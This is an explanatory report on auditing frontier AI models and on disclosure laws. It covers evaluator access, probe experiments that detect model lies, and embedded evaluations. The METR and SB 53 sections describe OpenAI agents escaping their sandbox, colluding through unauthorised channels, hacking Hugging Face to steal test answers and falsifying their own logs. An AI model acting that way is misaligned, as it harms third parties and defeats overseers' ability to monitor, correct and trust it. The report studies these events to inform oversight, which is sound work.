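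Answers are less informative when a provider has trained its model to refuse certain questions. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the knowledge. With white-box access, an auditor can briefly retrain a copy of the model and see whether it then gives the explanation. This test matters because anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

Other faults require outside-the-box access. To find out whether a model passed a medical exam because it had trained on the questions, an auditor has to search the training data.

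*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. The paper matches each level to one of the code's standards.

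| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the test results | "More innovative" processes |

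The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues say that black-box testers sometimes see a model's written reasoning, but Brundage and colleagues count that as grey-box access. Two providers could therefore describe the same arrangement differently, so an audit report should list what the auditor saw.

Auditors also need time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong.

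Deeper access also exposes more of the provider's secrets. Grey-box access can include the probability that a model gave to each word, and an evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from these probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues think providers can limit this risk by letting evaluators run agreed analyses through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights.

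### Three simulated audits

Auditors usually ask for more access and providers usually resist, but neither side has had much evidence of how much the extra access helps. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports three simulated audits designed to measure this. The researchers varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power the auditor had.

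The auditor in each case was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained for the task. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The audited model passed its input through hidden layers before producing an answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only that answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

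The first audit measured unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to make yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average results. If a model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. The probe could make between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

In the second audit, a dishonest provider sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe had to detect these substitutions across another 1,500 small models.

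The third audit used four openly available language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes after an instruction to deceive the user. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had received that instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

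For substitutions and lies, the researchers measured how often the probe rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with medium and large probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
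| Substituted answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | From 100 to 3,000 replies, score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies |

The unfairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. The auditor mostly needs enough answers, and seeing the hidden layers does little to make up for having too few. If a model approves about half of each group, an estimate of the gap from simply comparing approval rates has a standard error of 50 percentage points with two queries per group and 10 points with 50 queries per group.

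A substituted answer looks like any other, so a probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Giving it the raw score helped, as did giving it the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Goyal and colleagues think a provider would find it harder to fake many layers convincingly than to fake an answer. An auditor who could run the model independently would avoid this problem.

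Access to one hidden layer let the probe detect lies with far less data. With one hidden layer and 100 replies, it scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 replies, it scored 0.98. A provider that refuses to open the whole model might agree to show one layer, and the auditor would lose very little when checking for this kind of lie.

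How much access an auditor should get depends on the model, though. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help. A rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The probes were also worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie. The researchers tested them on models that denied knowing an answer, changed an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On one kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra data usually made these results slightly worse, and extra access did too for some lies, perhaps because the probes had learned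 to recognise an instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

To train a probe, an auditor needs examples of known lies. This seriously limits probes in real audits, because the most worrying lies are the ones nobody has caught.

The small models in the first two audits are also much smaller than a frontier model. Each took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers, the widest with 32 units. The charts show the best of 64 runs for every combination of resources, and a real auditor couldn't count on getting the best one. But cleverer probes might find more faults with the same access, so the results don't show that any fault is impossible to find. Probe size is only one way an auditor can use computing power, and the experiments didn't test access to weights, training data, logs or internal documents.

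Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Marks and others that did include some of these. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show which it needed.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

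A real investigation in 2026 relied mainly on records. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks inside systems meant to keep them off the internet and, usually, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these controls, cooperated through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

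Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with the company. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

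The original plan gave the investigators only two days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents whose part in the events was less obvious. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied about 1,300 records in total. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report.

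They also tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board the agents had used to communicate, then searched the records for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same method to check one set of company records against another, though it won't reveal anything missing from both.

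The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own logs as experiments. Nobody could have learned this by questioning ChatGPT from an ordinary account.

Reading the records took a great deal of computing power. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in six days. Three people could not have read the material unaided, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. Using a company's AI to audit the same company's AI is an obvious problem. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the team.

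The investigators could not send queries to the main model. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the team could read what the agents had done but could not test whether different instructions would have stopped them. OpenAI reports that, in later tests, ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. METR's investigation did not check that figure.

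The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had responded. OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed unauthorised messages in late May, but that leaders handling a security incident in July did not know how significant those messages were. It also admits that its monitoring of agents' reasoning was not running on the relevant tests. A company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so these admissions are probably true. But an outside investigator free to ask about them might have found more.

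OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let METR publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report.

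METR took no fee, but it acknowledges another pressure on its investigators, who knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They write that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could enter a factory and measure what came out of its chimney. The main problem was that the factory chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

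Auditors reported that 7% of the factories that kept the old system exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. According to independent measurements, the true share was 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

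Some auditors worked under both systems at once, using the same instruments, and reported more truthfully under the new one because their incentives were different. However, the trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' control over auditors and how much from the repeat measurements.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. An engineer can quickly repeat a chimney reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model was deceiving its user, and no law sets an acceptable amount of deception. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories once it knew the truth, which is probably why they cut their pollution. Still, the trial gives strong reason not to judge an audit by access alone.

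### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to the training, testing and use of their models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These embedded evaluators would work inside a provider under its confidentiality terms, an arrangement closer to a permanent version of METR's visit.

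*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes the best argument for embedded evaluators, which is that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain work from this arrangement, but OpenAI's own account supports the point. A two-day visit after a disaster also can't show whether a company had been ignoring warnings for months. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

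On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for its pilot. Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults in training.

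Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each evaluator, decides on requests for further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although these include the kind of model behind the Hugging Face incident. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings.

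Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its pilot with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

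Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

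Providers have also tried to control what evaluators tell the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for outside assessors, also asks for time to fix problems before publication.

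### How independent are they?

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September as a partner for embedded evaluation, seems to fail the last condition. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, so a harsh report could damage a product that Accenture helps to sell.

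Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should treat it more as technical help than as an outside check.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also questions the independence of the non-profits. Many evaluation groups share funders from the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into AI safety, and people move between the groups. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Agreement between METR and Transluce would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups, though none of this shows that anyone changed a finding.

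OpenAI's pilot removes one of Gujarat's problems for at least some evaluators, since Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI still chose the organisations and can decline to invite them back. The evaluators also have mostly different tasks, so nobody routinely repeats anyone else's work the way the engineers in Gujarat did. Giving a second team the same records for a random sample of questions would be a cheap improvement. A provider worried about exposing secrets to more people could have the second team work in the same secure room.

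Outsiders with ordinary accounts are much freer. They can choose their own questions and publish without the provider's approval, although the provider may close their accounts. The IMDEA researchers discovered without an invitation that chatbot sites were passing chat titles to trackers. The unfairness experiment suggests that outsiders could also find discrimination without seeing inside a model, if they can make enough queries. For that sort of audit, a guarantee that the provider won't block large numbers of test queries may be more useful than permission to work at its office.

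Embedded evaluators are more useful for faults that outsiders can't see, such as a dangerous internal model or a monitor that nobody switched on. In those cases the public has to rely on evaluators the provider selected, so their right to report what they asked for and didn't get is especially valuable. If Transluce requests the records of a training run and OpenAI refuses, readers will at least know that Transluce's findings don't draw on those records.

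The first four assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and inside OpenAI, not on how the company handles its customers' chats. Even if all four go well, the woman in Ohio won't learn from them who has read her question.

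## What AI laws and agreements require, and who sees the results

OpenAI chose the evaluators for its December pilot, decided which internal models they could use and kept the right to ask for redactions. A law can take such decisions away from a provider. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring providers of powerful AI models to disclose information. A federal bill was before Congress, and six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House.

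| Instrument | Whom it covers | What the public gets | What only an authority or the board gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (general-purpose models, since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Summary of training content, some summaries of safety reports | Technical documents, full safety reports, serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
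| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Providers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 (since January 2026) | Providers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training data | Nothing | None of its own |
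| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Critical safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (proposed) | Providers of frontier models, in three tiers | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audit reports, a register of larger providers | Critical safety incidents, unredacted audits | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
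| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | A plan for safety controls | A board committee's review of compliance | None |

### The laws already passed

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model and to publish a summary of the material used to train it. Providers must give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has issued a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

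Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. It turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signatories must also give the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most powerful models, but they have to publish a summary only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

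The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the EU AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for failing to report incidents with high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The same ceiling applies to general-purpose models.

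California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider must publish a report on the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and the languages it supports, and large providers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to JD Supra. Large providers must also publish their framework for managing such risks. Providers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the provider must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to DLA Piper (2025).

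AB 2013 requires disclosure only to the public. Providers must post a summary of their training data that covers where it came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The law requires only a high-level summary, so a user can learn that a provider trained on personal information but not whether hers was included. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

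New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Another law firm, Akerman, explains that California and New York make providers publish safety plans but have no clear way of verifying that providers follow them. Under the Illinois law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, outside auditors will check every year whether providers are following their plans.

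The fines vary far more than the duties. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million. A violation of SB 53 would cost the same company at most $1 million, about 26 minutes of revenue, so that fine would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

Federal officials have tried to stop the states from making such rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't displace those laws itself; only Congress or the courts could. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes this opposition but also describes an emerging consensus on making providers write and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

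### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them offline, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

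Although this sounds like the sort of event that an incident-reporting law should cover, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under any state law. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and most of the definition applies only if somebody was hurt.

| What providers must report | The Hugging Face breach |
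|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its provider to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

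Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply, and all its conditions have to hold at once. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass off stolen answers as their own work. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The breach happened during a test, but the test measured hacking skill inside a sandbox and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

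Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes AI more dangerous but point out that most improvements in AI do too. A break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state reached the same result, saying the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

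The deception rule is circular. To decide whether it must report, a provider has to know whether its model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown, but an investigation of the report would help answer those same questions. The provider also makes this judgement itself and has a commercial interest in finding nothing to report.

California would have learned little from a report anyway, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and how soon it warned the people affected. METR later answered some questions about the agents' behaviour, but it could investigate only because OpenAI invited it to.

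According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Act required OpenAI to report the breach, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The European Commission could therefore expect a report, while California, where OpenAI is based, could not. Herbosch warns that future incidents may fall outside the EU rules too.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill defined safety incidents more broadly, covering a model acting on its own even if nobody was hurt. But it also required the incident to increase the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that the breach didn't qualify.

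In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had already described the breach in public, so having to report similar breaches would add little to its burden. Smaller rivals would find new duties harder to meet. These are reasons to look closely at OpenAI's wording, but they don't justify keeping a definition that misses sandbox escapes.

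A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and officials would need the staff to read them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main decisions California still has to make. Arnold and Llerena suggest that providers send short notices about many kinds of surprising or dangerous behaviour, and longer reports only about the worst. Providers could report less urgent events periodically, after dealing with the emergency.

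### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The sponsors also want one national standard instead of different rules in each state.

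The bill would require a report within 72 hours, even if no harm resulted, whenever someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceived its provider to escape controls, or the provider lost control of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, but recommends that Congress write that into the definition.

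Duties would increase with a company's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model, even without revenue. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. Companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, thresholds that perhaps five companies exceed, would need a licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months.

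The public would get more from these audits than from most of the arrangements now in use. Under the bill described in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a provider would have to publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive the unredacted version and could check whether the company had removed information because it was dangerous or only because it was embarrassing. Nobody else could check this, because the bill exempts the assessment reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records.

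The under secretary would still depend on what companies chose to report. A report would need only the incident's date, why it qualified as an incident and whether it involved internal use of the model, unless regulators later asked for more. The bill grants no power to subpoena documents. It also omits the whistle-blower protection that its sponsors had included in an earlier draft, so an employee who reported an incident through the confidential channel could lose her job for it.

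Under the FRONTIER Act, if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then issue a renewable order for up to 90 days. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, and Congress would receive a copy of each order.

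The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. AB 2013 would probably survive because it concerns training data in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while a federal market in safety verification would take years to develop. The bill's timetable partly supports this objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting channel, and providers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. Unless Congress kept the state duties in force until then, Californians could know less for some months than they do now.

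The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, stresses that the bill's basic duties would apply to every frontier provider regardless of size. But the bill has made little visible progress. The last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

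### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its four commitments had no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date.

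The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind describes the Hugging Face breach fairly well. If the controls work, they may do more good than another reporting rule, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether they do. As Stan points out, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no set date to finish. None of the published deadlines requires a company to release its auditor's findings, or even to send them to the government.

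A company could therefore meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and holding a board meeting in January. It could also choose an auditor with little AI experience. Desai calls this freedom a giant loophole, although her own firm would gain if the government required accredited auditors.

Some information may still reach the public. The companies have to announce their timetables, and a company that misses a date will have to explain the delay to the White House and probably to reporters. A company that misleads its customers about keeping a voluntary promise may also break consumer law, just as it may by misleading them about following its privacy policy.

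### A testing framework that only companies have seen

The government has also kept its own rules secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a process for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days in advance. The Next Web reports that an earlier plan would have required a 90-day review.

On 4 August officials described the finished framework to a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they would not publish it. Axios first reported this in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor added that the officials still planned a public event to promote the framework, and that the White House did not respond when asked why the text would stay private.

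Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls. It then worked with the company on security before letting them return. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6. The executive order says that the framework is not a licensing requirement, but a company that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse a review.

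*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations with very different politics, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and help the largest companies, since smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings. Semafor also found that companies may not volunteer for a review if they don't know what it involves.

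*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Trahan argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it, and her bill would create such an agency.

There is a reasonable argument for hiding part of the framework. Test questions have to stay secret to be useful, and the framework could show a foreign government which abilities worry American officials most. But this doesn't justify hiding which models qualify for review, who reviews them, how long the review takes or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. A foreign government such as Britain's could learn those facts without getting any closer to the test questions. In early September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued the administration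 under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates AI models and is supposed to be independent. In November the public heard, again from the press, that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This doesn't show that anybody changed a test result, but a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model, or a user deciding whether to trust the centre's verdict, would want to know who its staff answer to.

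### Disputes over who tests and who publishes

The heads of the three leading American AI companies all said in summer 2026 that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should be in charge, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. It would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries.

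In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier ones. The institute has no legal power to demand a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI, but gives no reason for the company's decision. The American export controls of June may have made Anthropic wary of showing a new model to a foreign government, but this is a guess.

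On the same day, Anthropic promised METR, which had investigated the breach at OpenAI, "wide-ranging access". METR may well examine the model as carefully as the British institute would have, but the institute answers to an elected government and can warn British hospitals or power companies about what it finds. METR needs the company's permission to examine the model and an agreement about what it may publish.

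Those agreements were still under negotiation in October. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the control over publication both companies sought in private. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended redactions as protecting confidential information.

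The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator might see how a company trains a model that cost billions of dollars. But one person told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of a new training method might explain both why a model is so capable and why it deceives people. The company and the evaluator would then disagree about the most important paragraph in the report, and under a private contract the company has the stronger position.

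The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one of the companies at a time. An observer could prevent theft, but staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. If the bar applied to whole organisations and not only to individuals, an evaluation organisation could have only one of these companies as a client at a time, which would make it more dependent on that client and less able to compare the companies' safeguards.

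### Demands that companies can't refuse

Some government bodies can get information from a company without its consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices.

This power doesn't depend on any AI law, and it would let the agency compare a provider's internal records with its promises to users. The agency could investigate questions that none of the AI laws address, such as whether a company deletes chats when it says it does. It can also subpoena messages and drafts that no company would put in a published framework.

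California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not cover. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November, claiming that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could therefore learn far more than an incident report would have told it, but years later and at much greater expense.

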